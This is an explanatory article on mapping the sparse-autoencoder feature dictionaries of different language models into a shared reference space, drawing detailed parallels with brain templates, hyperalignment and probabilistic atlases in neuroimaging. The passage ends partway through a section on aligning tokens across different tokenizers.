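# Registering the feature dictionaries of AI models to a shared reference, as brain atlases do for brains

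## Feature dictionaries and brain templates

A feature dictionary is a list of the recurring patterns that interpretability researchers find when they break down a neural network's internal activity. One entry might respond to chess commentary and another to French text. Once the entries are labeled, a person can follow activity that would otherwise be bare numbers. Each dictionary applies to only one model, and researchers who repeat the process on a second model, or on the same model from another random start, get a different list. Brain researchers had a similar problem because no two brains have the same shape. They dealt with it by mapping every brain into one standard set of coordinates with named regions. Several groups now want a similar reference for AI models, so that they can map a new model's features into it and look up what those features mean.

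### Activations and neurons

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. The length of this vector is the model's width, which is 768 in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama 3 8B. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The activation at a given layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

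Each position in an activation vector is, loosely speaking, a neuron. In language models, a neuron rarely stands for just one thing, so it is hard to interpret an activation one number at a time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

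The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if it gives each feature its own direction and lets the directions overlap a little. In one experiment, they trained a network to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon. Overlapping features interfere with each other, but rare features seldom occur together, so the interference stays small. Large models have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows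 exponentially with the number of dimensions.

It is less certain how much of this carries over to large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition as a hypothesis and cites work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Whatever causes polysemantic neurons, a direction in the space of activations is usually a better unit to read than a single neuron.

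### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that searches for such directions. Researchers run a large body of text through a model, collect the activations at one layer, and train the SAE to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions out of many. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the first half, the encoder, computes

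$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big)$$

and the second half, the decoder, computes

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

The activation $x$ has $d$ numbers, and $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is a learned offset of the same length. The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has $n$ rows and $d$ columns, where $n$ is the size of the dictionary and usually much larger than $d$. Multiplying it by the activation gives $n$ scores, one per feature. The TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ has $d$ rows and $n$ columns, and each column is one feature's decoder direction. The feature adds this vector, multiplied by its strength in $z$, to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to make the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ small. A feature is a decoder direction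 together with its strength on each token, and the $n$ features make up the feature dictionary.

As a toy example, suppose a model's activations have three numbers, and an SAE for it has five features, $k = 2$ and an offset of zero. The activation on the token "Paris" in a French sentence is (2, 3, 4). Let the encoder's rows equal the decoder directions, as they do when Gao and colleagues start training. Each feature's score is then the dot product of the activation with that feature's decoder direction.

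| Feature | Decoder direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, French text | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 2, city name | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 5 |
| 3, date | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| 4, program code | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | −1.2 | 0 |
| 5, chess | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | −0.8 | 0 |

The decoder adds up what remains: 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 3, 4). Two active features account for the whole activation. Reading the second neuron alone would have been misleading, because its value of 3 comes from the city name here, but a date feature at strength 3.75 would also have produced a 3.

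Real SAEs are larger and less exact. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers commonly set $k$ between 32 and 150, and the dictionary may hold thousands or millions of features. Older SAEs had no TopK rule. Their training loss included a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths, which kept most features at zero but also shrank the active ones. The standard measure of quality is explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces. A second test is to put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how well the model still predicts text. When Gao and colleagues did this with a 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Even a very large dictionary therefore leaves out a good deal of the model, as will an atlas built from such dictionaries.

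An SAE also supplies no labels. A researcher, or more often another language model, reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and writes a description. The model may not actually use what an entry represents, since the SAE is trained only to reconstruct. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that both predict a concept and causally affect its expression. Elhage and colleagues instead treated a feature as a property of the input to which any sufficiently large network will reliably devote a neuron. Under that definition, a feature must recur across models, which a dictionary from a single model cannot show.

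### Why two dictionaries do not line up

The numbering of features in a dictionary is arbitrary. In the toy dictionary, city names could just as well have been feature 5. Paulo and Belrose (2025) illustrate this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by shuffling an SAE. Randomly reordering the encoder's rows, and the decoder's columns to match, produces an SAE whose matrices look quite different but which computes the same function with the same features. Anyone comparing two dictionaries therefore has to search for corresponding features.

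Two SAEs trained on the same activations of the same model express their decoder directions in the same $d$ coordinates. Researchers normally hold every direction to length one, so the angle between two directions is a reasonable measure of their similarity. The angle is no longer a reasonable measure when the SAEs come from different models. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so one can apply an invertible linear transformation to its vectors, undo it in the weights that take them as input, and get a model that behaves identically even though every coordinate has changed. The axes are meaningful inside a transformer's MLP blocks, where a non-linear function acts on each number separately, but the order of the neurons is still arbitrary. If the models differ in width, the angle cannot be computed, because a direction with 768 coordinates and one with 4,096 are in different spaces.

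A researcher can change the random start of the SAE (the SAE seed) or of the language model (the model seed). Changing the SAE seed leaves the language model and its activations as they were, so any difference between the two dictionaries comes from the SAE. When Paulo and Belrose changed only this seed, only 30 per cent of the features in a large dictionary for Llama 3 8B had a counterpart under the second seed. Changing the model seed means training the whole model again, with new weights, new axes and possibly new features, and the new model's SAE also has its own random start. A poor match between two models may therefore come from the models or only from their SAEs. The disagreement between SAE seeds on a single model is the baseline for telling which.

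Models of different sizes, or from different developers, differ in more than their random starting weights. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) lists differences in width, architecture, activation scale and tokenization, the rule by which a model cuts text into tokens. Under two tokenizers, the third token of a sentence in one model may be only half of the second token in another. Dictionary size also complicates matching, because a feature for "bank" in a small dictionary can split into "investment bank" and "river bank" in a larger one, leaving one entry with two counterparts.

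### Templates, registration and probabilistic atlases

A brain scanner divides the head into small cubes, or voxels, and records a value in each. The same voxel falls on different tissue in different people, because brains differ in size, shape and folding. A template is a standard brain image to which researchers align all the others. *Multi-modal brain data exploration software for imaging transcriptomics* (Peherstorfer, Burger and colleagues, 2026) defines the reference space as the coordinate system in which a template sits. The current standard template for human brains, ICBM 152, is an average of 152 scans.

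Registration maps an individual brain into those coordinates. It usually has two stages, as *Untapped Neuroimaging Tools for Neuro-Oncology* describes. The software first rotates, shifts, scales and shears the whole image. Then it warps the image locally, stretching some parts and squeezing others, until the finer anatomy matches the template.

An atlas adds labelled regions to a template, which has no labels of its own. A probabilistic atlas also gives, for each location in the reference space, the share of individuals in whom that location belongs to the region. To make one, researchers mark the region in each of many brains, register the brains to the template, and count how many of the marked regions cover each location. *Organization, fine structure, and stereotaxic maps of the human Bed nucleus* does this for one small structure deep in the brain, giving each voxel a value from 0 to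 100 per cent. *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data* (Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues, 2022) does it for language areas in 806 people. The counterpart for AI models would be a feature's recurrence rate, the share of other dictionaries in which it has a match above a set threshold.

The parallel has some precedent. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) places brains and artificial networks in a single framework. It calls bringing two systems into a shared space "bridging", whether the systems are two scanned brains or two trained models.

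| Neuroimaging | AI models | Where the likeness gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Individual brain | Individual model | Researchers can copy a model exactly and rerun it at will |
| Voxel | Neuron | Neighbouring voxels tend to respond alike; neighbouring neurons need not |
| Template | Reference space | A template is often an average of scans; a reference space may be one model's dictionary |
| Labelled region | Labelled feature | Regions divide up the brain; features overlap, and many are active at once |
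| Anatomical variation | Differences by seed, size and family | Brains vary around one body plan; model families can differ in their basic design |

By far the largest difference between brains and feature dictionaries is that brains share a coarse anatomy. *A precision functional atlas of personalized network topography and probabilities*, which draws on data from more than 9,900 people, reports that functional networks have a similar general location from person to person, though their exact layout varies greatly. Registration software therefore starts with two images that already look much alike and refines the fit.

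Model activations have no anatomy from which to start registration. *TopoLM* (2024) describes the spatial arrangement of neurons on the cortex as "entirely lacking" from today's language models. It adds one by giving each unit a position and including a term in the training loss that encourages nearby units to respond alike. *Topoformer* (2025) gets a similar effect by changing the attention layers. In ordinary models, the closest equivalent to anatomy is the order of the layers. A researcher can at least pair a layer three-quarters of the way up one model with a layer three-quarters of the way up another, but a unit's position within its layer doesn't help with matching.

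Registration between models has to start from function because models have no common anatomy. Researchers give both models the same texts, record the activations, and look for a map that makes the two sets of responses agree. Neuroimaging also has functional methods, the best known of which is hyperalignment, because warping brains to a common anatomy loses information where individuals differ. Models are easier to measure than brains. A scanning session in the language study lasted an hour or two, whereas anyone with a model's weights can run millions of passages through it and read every neuron without measurement noise.

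### One set of labels for many models

The practical motive for a shared reference is to reduce the work of interpreting each new model. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) calls this work a "transparency tax". Researchers must train an SAE for each layer of each model, generate descriptions of its features and check them, which typically means processing billions of tokens. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, alone contains millions of features that need descriptions. The developer may well have replaced the model by the time the work is finished.

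Puri and colleagues propose labelling only one dictionary, from the small model Gemma 2 2B, and using it as the reference space. They fit a simple map to it from each new model, using only shared texts, and transfer the labels to that model. They estimate the saving at one to two orders of magnitude. Ognev and colleagues instead train one dictionary for four models together, but they also judge success by "whether a label written once holds in every model".

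Inheriting a label saves work only if the label is true of the new model. A label summarises the texts that activated a feature in the original model, and a map between two models can be good on average but still misplace a particular feature. A mistaken description in a shared reference also passes to every model attached to it, so it misleads people studying any of those models, not just one.

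## How brain researchers register individuals to a template

Brain researchers' first reference came from one individual, a weakness that any first reference is likely to have. They later replaced it with an average across individuals. They then found that aligning people's anatomy did not align its function, so they had to align the brain's responses directly.

### From one brain to an average brain

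An atlas that Talairach and Tournoux published in 1988 was the standard reference for many years. They made it from the brain of one 60-year-old Frenchwoman, cut after her death into slices 3 to 4 mm apart, according to *Probabilistic MRI Brain Anatomical Atlases Based on 1,000 Chinese Subjects*. The atlas gives every point in the brain three coordinates, so two laboratories can check whether they have found activity in the same place. Researchers used it for other people's brains, although its foreword warned that "this method is valid with precision only for the brain under consideration". Dickie, Shenkin and colleagues (2017) quote this warning in *Whole Brain Magnetic Resonance Image Atlases*, a review of 66 atlases.

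The Montreal Neurological Institute (MNI) switched to a template averaged from many brains. As *Perspectives on Optimized Transcranial Electrical Stimulation Based on Spatial Electric Field Modeling* recounts, its researchers marked landmarks by hand on 250 MRI scans and scaled each scan to match the landmarks' positions in the Talairach atlas. They averaged these scans, used software to register another 55 to the average, and then averaged all 305. The resulting template, MNI305, defines MNI space. For its successor, MNI152, they registered 152 scans to MNI305 using nine numbers per brain: a shift, a rotation and a stretch for each of the three axes. These adjustments apply to the whole brain and can't align each fold of the cortex separately, so folds that differ between people blur in the average.

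The 2009 edition of MNI152 deals with this by warping each brain locally. *CerebrA, registration and manual label correction of Mindboggle-101 atlas for MNI-ICBM152 template* describes the method as group-wise, meaning that the brains are registered together instead of one by one to a fixed target. Non-linear warps are now standard for individual studies too. Researchers compute the warp from a sharp anatomical scan, then apply it to the person's functional MRI (fMRI) data, which track brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.

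An averaged template reflects the people whose brains were scanned to make it. Those scanned for MNI305 had a mean age of 23, and 239 of the 305 were men. Those scanned for MNI152 were between 18 and 44. Older brains have larger fluid-filled spaces and less tissue, and Dickie and colleagues warn that registering them to a young template can expand them too much or distort particular regions. Adult templates also lead software to misclassify tissue in children's scans. Few of the 66 atlases included people over 60 or between 5 and 18. Some groups have responded by building templates for particular populations, including a Korean one from 78 people and a Chinese one from 1,000, but each new template adds another coordinate system.

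MNI305 took its landmarks from the Talairach atlas, but the two differ substantially. *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* warns that a position "in Talairach space" means little unless the researchers name the template and the registration method. Even with the same template, different software can put the same structure in different places. The proposal to use one Gemma 2 2B dictionary as the reference for other language models is closer to the Talairach atlas, which is based on a single brain, than to an MNI template, which averages many. It may work well, but any peculiarities of that model or SAE become part of the coordinate system.

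### Why matching anatomy does not match function

Two brains can have well-aligned folds and still differ in function at the same coordinates. *Bayesian Functional Registration of fMRI Activation Maps* (Wang, Datta and Lindquist, 2021) reviews the evidence for this. The primary visual cortex is up to twice as large in some people as in others. Area MT, which responds to visual motion, can shift by more than 2 cm even after anatomical alignment. The cingulate sulcus, a groove on the inner surface of each hemisphere, is single in most people but doubled in a substantial minority, and no smooth warp can turn one groove into two.

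A typical group study fits a separate statistical model at each of roughly 100,000 voxels. If a voxel falls in a motion area in one person and outside it in another, the model mixes signals from inside and outside that area. Researchers commonly blur everyone's data until nearby activity overlaps, but this removes the fine detail that a modern scanner can record.

In *A Reduced-Dimension fMRI Shared Response Model* (2015), Chen, Chen and colleagues measured how much this blurring helps. They used scans of 16 people watching an episode of the television series *Sherlock*, and looked at a region towards the back of the brain's inner surface. They randomly split the viewers into two groups, averaged the activity in each group, and correlated the two averages across voxels at each moment. The mean correlation was 0.26 without blurring and rose steadily with more blurring. The viewers evidently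 shared a response to the episode, but its fine-grained layout differed between people.

### Hyperalignment rotates responses into a common space

Hyperalignment aligns brains by their patterns of response, ignoring where each response is located. *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space in Human Ventral Temporal Cortex* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method. While someone watches a film, a region with 500 voxels gives 500 numbers at each moment, which define a point in a 500-dimensional space. The point traces a path as the film runs. Two viewers' paths may have much the same shape even though no voxel in one brain behaves like a particular voxel in the other.

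Let $B_i$ be person $i$'s data, with one row per moment and one column per voxel. Hyperalignment looks for one matrix $R_i$ per person that solves

$$\min_{R_1,\dots,R_N}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert B_iR_i-M\rVert_F^2,\qquad M=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}B_iR_i .$$

$M$ is the group's average response in the common space, and the double bars with the subscript $F$ mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In the original version, each $R_i$ must be orthogonal ($R_i^\top R_i=I$), so it can rotate or reflect a person's data but not stretch them, and the distance between a person's responses to any two scenes stays the same. Statisticians call this problem generalized Procrustes analysis.

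With only two people there is an exact answer, called Procrustes alignment. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\lVert B_1R-B_2\rVert_F^2=\lVert B_1\rVert_F^2+\lVert B_2\rVert_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(R^\top B_1^\top B_2\big).$$

Only the last term depends on $R$, so the best rotation makes that term largest. This rotation is $R=UV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition $B_1^\top B_2=U\Sigma V^\top$, which factors a matrix into two orthogonal matrices and a diagonal one.

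As a toy example, suppose we measure two voxels in each brain while Anna and Ben look at a face and a house, and Ben also looks at a chair.

| Picture | Anna's response | Ben's response | Ben's response after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | (3, 4) | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| House | (−4, 3) | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) |
| Chair | not shown | (5, 5) | (−1, 7) |

Voxel by voxel the two look unrelated. Ben has one voxel for faces and one for houses, while both of Anna's voxels react to both pictures. The Procrustes solution, fitted only on the face and the house, is

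$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

and it carries Ben's responses exactly onto Anna's. It also predicts that a chair will produce (−1, 7) in Anna. A researcher can then show Anna a chair and find out.

With three or more people, there is no closed-form solution, because $M$ depends on every rotation and every rotation depends on $M$. Researchers therefore alternate between solving for the rotations and solving for $M$. With $M$ fixed, finding each person's $R_i$ is an ordinary two-matrix Procrustes problem, and with the rotations fixed, $M$ is the mean. Haxby and colleagues first aligned two people, then aligned a third to the average of those two, and so on until they had added everyone. In a second pass, they aligned each person to the average from the first pass and recomputed the average. A last pass gave each person's final rotation.

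Andreella, Finos and Lindquist (2022), in *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information*, point out that hyperalignment can produce a different common space if people are added in a different order, so a study of $m$ people has $m!$ possible solutions. Generalized Procrustes analysis has infinitely many, since rotating the whole common space doesn't change any distance in it. To make the solution unique, they favour rotations that mix nearby voxels. They replace $B_i^\top M$ in the decomposition with $B_i^\top M+kF$, where $F$ has larger entries for voxels that are closer together and $k$ sets how strongly the method favours such rotations. This method doesn't help with ordinary language models, because their neurons have no positions.

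Because the common space can be rotated freely, its axes mean nothing in themselves, which matters to anyone who wants to label them. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment*, argue that brains share the relationships among their responses, and that what any single voxel responds to is secondary. They found a direction in the space for the well-studied distinction between faces and objects, but it was not one of the main axes. It accounted for only 7 per cent of the variance in responses to a film, while the direction along which responses varied most accounted for 22 per cent.

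A feature dictionary, by contrast, is a list of particular directions. Researchers can run the same algorithm on the activations of AI models, but a rotation that fits two models well would not show whether their dictionaries contain the same directions.

### Everyone has to watch the same film

The objective compares the $B_i$ row by row, so corresponding rows must be responses to the same stimulus. In the 2011 study, 21 people watched all of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in the scanner, which gave 2,205 time points. Haxby and colleagues chose a feature film because the rotation can only align the kinds of response that the stimulus evokes.

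They tested this by fitting the rotations on still pictures instead of the film. Rotations fitted on pictures of faces and objects, or of animals, worked well for the same sort of picture but poorly for the film, because the pictures had covered only a small part of the space. Rotations fitted on the film worked for the film and both sets of pictures.

Wang and colleagues note that using a film suits areas involved in seeing and hearing better than the prefrontal and limbic networks, and that nobody had tested the method on responses such as pain. Watching the film also takes up to two hours in the scanner. Researchers can avoid the film by aligning patterns of connectivity, meaning how strongly each location's activity correlates with activity elsewhere in the brain. The rows then represent places in the brain instead of moments in a film, so people don't need to have seen the same thing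 and can even lie at rest. For language models, choosing the texts presents a similar problem to choosing the film.

### Working in small patches

A single rotation for the whole cortex could mix voxels from the front and back of the brain. Researchers prevent this with searchlights, small overlapping patches that together cover the cortex. They first align everyone's brains anatomically, then fit a Procrustes rotation within each patch and add the results into one large matrix per person. *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* used patches of 20 mm and an hour of film.

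Larger patches can accommodate larger differences between people but give a less precise location, and Haxby and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had systematically studied which size is best. The combined matrix is also no longer orthogonal. It mostly preserves distances within a patch but not across the brain, which Andreella and colleagues consider a real loss. Because the method works in patches, it relies on coarse anatomy to determine which voxels can mix.

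### How much hyperalignment gained

The standard test is to guess what a person was seeing from their brain response, using only other people's data as a reference. For the film, Haxby and colleagues fitted the rotations on one half and tested them on the other. They compared a person's response to an 18-second segment with the other viewers' average responses to that segment and to more than 1,000 others. The guess was correct only if the response correlated best with the average for the same segment. For the pictures, they fitted the rotations on the film and trained a classifier on the other participants' data. All the results come from the ventral temporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that helps to recognise objects.

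| What the classifier had to identify | Chance | Anatomical alignment | Hyperalignment | Trained on the same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-second film segment | under 1% | 32.0% | 70.6% | not possible |
| One of seven kinds of face or object | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| One of six animal species | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |

The last two columns are the most impressive part. After hyperalignment, other people's data were as useful for reading a person's brain as that person's own data. (A same-person test was impossible for the film because each segment played only once.)

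The task is harder across the whole cortex because the patches are small and many have little to do with the film. Average accuracy was 1.0 per cent with anatomical alignment, 10.4 per cent with alignment by connectivity and 13.7 per cent with hyperalignment, while chance was below 0.1 per cent.

Researchers need to test a rotation on new data because a rotation in 500 dimensions has 124,750 adjustable numbers and can make two people's data look alike partly by fitting noise. A close fit on the data used to find the rotation is therefore weak evidence that the two brains have anything in common. The picture tests are more convincing because they took place in separate experiments.

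Hyperalignment makes the differences between people smaller but more informative, because it removes some apparent differences that are really misalignment. In *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies*, Feilong, Guntupalli and Haxby (2021) used connectivity patterns from 876 people to predict their scores on a general measure of intelligence. Averaged over brain regions, fine-grained patterns accounted for 27.3 per cent of the variance in scores after hyperalignment, compared with 17.6 per cent after a conventional alignment of the cortical surface.

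### The Shared Response Model fixes a smaller space

The original form of hyperalignment keeps as many dimensions as there are voxels. Haxby and colleagues later found that they could discard most of these dimensions. With 35 dimensions, accuracy was 68.3 per cent on film segments, 64.8 per cent on faces and objects, and 67.6 per cent on animals, all close to the results with the full 1,000.

Chen and colleagues build the reduction into the model from the start. Their Shared Response Model writes each person's data as

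$$X_i=W_iS+E_i,\qquad W_i^\top W_i=I_k .$$

$X_i$ has one row per voxel and one column per moment, the reverse of $B_i$'s layout. The matrix $S$ holds $k$ shared time courses, and the researcher chooses $k$ to be far smaller than the number of voxels. Each column of $W_i$ gives the weight of one shared time course in each of person $i$'s voxels, and $E_i$ is the part of $X_i$ that the shared time courses don't explain.

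Fitting again alternates between the shared part and the individual parts. Chen and colleagues minimise $\lVert X_i-W_iS\rVert_F^2$, the error in reconstructing each person's original data from the shared part. The alternative is to minimise $\lVert W_i^\top X_i-S\rVert_F^2$, so that everyone's data match once projected into the small space. When they tried this, accuracy on new data often fell as the training error improved, probably because the projections match most easily along directions in which everyone's brain activity varies little. An SAE's training loss also measures reconstruction error, and a dictionary shared between models would risk capturing little of their activity if it were fitted only to make their projections match.

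On the *Sherlock* data, a model with as many dimensions as the region had voxels (813) did about as well as 6 mm blurring, the strongest tested. With only 50 dimensions, the correlation between the two groups was 33 per cent higher than with that blurring. A smaller space makes the model keep what people share and drop much of the noise. It also distorts the distances between responses, which hyperalignment preserves, so it is better suited to studying shared responses than the full geometry of each person's responses.

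A researcher can easily add a person to an existing model by showing them the same film, holding $S$ fixed and solving only for the new $W_j$. Nobody else's map changes. Two models fitted separately usually have different axes, so a researcher has to find another rotation to align them. If researchers built several references for AI models, they would have to register the references to one another as well as registering each model to a reference.

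### Counting how often an area appears in the same place

Unlike these common spaces, the probabilistic language atlas LanA records how often a place belongs to the language network. Lipkin and colleagues began with a localizer, a short task that finds an area in one person by comparing two conditions. Most of their 806 participants read sentences and strings of pronounceable made-up words. Comparing brain responses to the two picks out areas that process language and excludes those that only process print.

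The researchers registered each brain to the MNI template and ranked its voxels by how reliably they responded more to language than to the control condition. They gave the top 10 per cent a value of 1 and the rest 0, then averaged these maps across people, voxel by voxel. The average at each voxel is the share of people for whom that voxel was in the top 10 per cent.

They took a fixed percentage because the strength of the fMRI signal varies between people for reasons that have nothing to do with language, such as sleepiness. They also published versions with a fixed statistical threshold. Those maps look similar, but each number is instead the share of people in whom the voxel responded significantly. Any recurrence rate for features will likewise depend on the threshold that defines a match.

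The highest value anywhere in LanA is 0.82, compared with 0.10 expected by chance, so the location of language areas is largely consistent across people. Yet even that voxel lies outside the language maps of about 145 of the 806 people. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 804 of them, using registration along the folded surface of the cortex instead of through the volume, the highest value rose to 0.90. Because the people and their scans were nearly the same, part of the apparent difference between brains came from the registration method. A low value therefore doesn't by itself show that people differ.

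Lipkin and colleagues say that LanA should not replace a localizer when a researcher can run one. Away from the atlas's peaks, a voxel may belong to the language network in one person and to a different network in another. Averaging over an atlas region therefore mixes language tissue with other tissue and underestimates how strongly the language areas respond. They recommend the atlas when a localizer is impossible, as with old studies, or for interpreting the position of an injury. The atlas also represents some people better than others, because over half the participants were in their twenties or just under and very few were left-handed.

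The same laboratory now combines group maps with individual localizer data. In *The Extended Language Network*, Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026) overlaid the maps of 706 native English speakers, this time taking the top 20 per cent of voxels in each. The highest overlap was about 0.78. They divided the overlap map into 27 areas, then used each person's localizer data to choose which voxels to study within each area. This method would suit language models well. Researchers could use a shared atlas to identify which of a new model's features might correspond to a labelled entry, then test the new model to confirm the match.

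### Keeping a map for every individual

LanA's main product is a group map, though its makers also released the individual ones. The MIDB Precision Brain Atlas, named after the Masonic Institute for the Developing Brain, focuses on individual maps. *A precision functional atlas of personalized network topography and probabilities* describes a collection of 53,273 of them. One of its methods correlates the activity at each location with activity across the rest of the brain, compares the resulting pattern of correlations with a template for each known network, and assigns the location to the network whose template matches best.

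The group frequency maps built from these individual maps are very stable. For the frontoparietal network, which helps to control attention and planning, maps from two separate sets of about 3,000 children correlated at 0.9996. Individual maps are much less stable. In ten children with longer scans, the researchers made one map from each half of a child's data and scored their agreement on a scale where 1 means identical. The scores averaged 0.42, which was enough to tell a child's map from other children's. With thousands of individuals, errors in single maps average out, so a precise group map can be built from imprecise individual ones. The same could happen with a large panel of AI models.

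The researchers used the frequencies to select locations that belonged to the same network in at least 75 per cent of children, which left 80 regions. When they used these regions to relate brain connectivity to executive function, results from 702 children were as reliable as results from 1,250 children with a widely used set of regions based on group averages. In another test, on ten people, they chose a point in the frontal lobe with a 0.75 probability of belonging to the frontoparietal network. In most of the ten, activity at this point was negatively correlated with activity in a deeper area that matters for choosing brain stimulation targets. At a nearby point with a probability of 0.35, the relationship was inconsistent.

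High-consensus regions are reliable partly because they leave out the places where people differ. The atlas also allows a location to belong to several networks. In some individuals, eight to ten networks overlap at one location, which an atlas that assigned each location to a single network would not show.

### Three products for a model atlas

Neuroimaging has produced common coordinates, frequency maps and individual maps, and a project for AI models could copy any of them without the others.

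| Product | In neuroimaging | For AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Common coordinates | MNI space; the common space of hyperalignment or the Shared Response Model | A reference space, with a map into it from each model |
| Frequency map | LanA | The recurrence rate of each feature across a stated set of models |
| Individual maps | Localizer results; the MIDB collection | Each model's own feature dictionary, with its matches to the reference and the features that have none |

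Common coordinates are enough to predict one model's activations from another's, but they don't include a list of features. A frequency map needs such a list and a rule for what counts as a match, and errors in the coordinates will lower its frequencies. Finding out whether a particular model has a particular feature requires the individual map, because even at a recurrence rate of 0.82, nearly one model in five would have no match, and the rate alone could not identify which ones.

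## Choosing the models, layers and texts to compare

A feature's recurrence rate depends on which models researchers compare, just as LanA's values depend on its participants. Before matching features, researchers also have to decide which tokens to pair, which layers to read, how to scale the activations and which texts to use. A poor choice can hide features the models share or make different features look the same.

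### Which models to compare

| Population | What differs | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several SAEs on one model | The SAE seed | How far dictionaries disagree when the model is the same | Anything about other models |
| Several seeds of one model | The starting weights, and often the order of the training text | Whether a feature depends on luck in training | Whether it would survive a change of data or design |
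| Several sizes in one family | Width, number of layers | Which features appear or split as models grow | Whether they are peculiar to one developer's recipe |
| Several families | Nearly everything | Whether a feature is common among current models | Why some models lack it |

Several SAEs trained on one model are worth including in every study because they supply the baseline, and this population takes the least compute to produce. Ognev and colleagues matched each feature in one dictionary to the feature in another whose activation strengths correlated with it best. The median correlation was only 0.77 for two SAEs on the same Qwen3 model, so the median of about 0.45 between different models should be judged against 0.77 rather than 1. That baseline comes from a single pair of seeds. The study also has no second training run of any language model, so it can't separate the effect of the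 model seed from the effect of the model family.

Two public collections help fill this gap. MultiBERTs contains 25 BERT-base models trained by the same recipe, but with different starting weights and a different order of training text. PolyPythias adds 45 training runs to the existing Pythia models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the originals, there are ten models at each size. Models within each collection share a tokenizer, so researchers can pair their activations token by token. However, all these models are small and old by current standards, and BERT reads text in both directions, unlike current chat models.

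The number of models limits how precise a recurrence rate can be. With five models, each feature can have matches in at most four other dictionaries, so its rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. If the models are independent draws from a larger population and the true rate is $p$, the standard error with $n$ other models is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a true rate of 80 per cent, the standard error is 20 percentage points with four other models and about 8 with the 24 available in MultiBERTs.

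Models with different names may not be independent. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Qwen3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, and a DeepSeek model with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in both Qwen and the DeepSeek model. But DeepSeek made that model by further training a Qwen3 8B model, so the two findings are closer to one observation than two. Similarly, the three models that Puri and colleagues attached to their atlas are all versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

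The choice of reference models also determines what looks unusual, just as a template made from young adults makes an old brain look abnormal. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, found that Qwen2.5's treatment of political topics stood out against a reference panel of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo. They warn that it might not have stood out if the panel had included closer relatives of Qwen.

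The most informative design would nest these populations by training several SAE seeds on each model seed, at several sizes, in more than one family. This would take a lot of compute, since training three SAEs for each of the 50 models in PolyPythias and the original suite would require 150 SAEs per layer studied.

### Pairing activations when models cut text differently

When two models have different tokenizers, researchers can't pair their activations by token position. Jiralerspong and Bricken pair them with an algorithm that compares the text itself, and Ognev and colleagues extend the algorithm to any number of models.

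The algorithm moves through all the models' token sequences together. It opens a window containing one token per model and converts each window back into text. If the texts differ, it adds the next token to the window with the shortest text and compares again. Once all the windows contain the same text, it keeps each model's activation at the last token of its window and opens new windows just after it. For example, suppose model A splits "unbelievable" into un|believ|able and model B splits it into unbeliev|able. The windows first match at "unbeliev", so the algorithm keeps model A's activation at "believ" and model B's at "unbeliev". The next windows both contain "able", so it keeps both models' activations at that token.

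| Step | Model A's window | Model B's window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | un | unbeliev | Different; A's is shorter, so extend it |
| 2 | un + believ | unbeliev | Same; close at character 8 |
| 3 | able | able | Same; close at character 12 |

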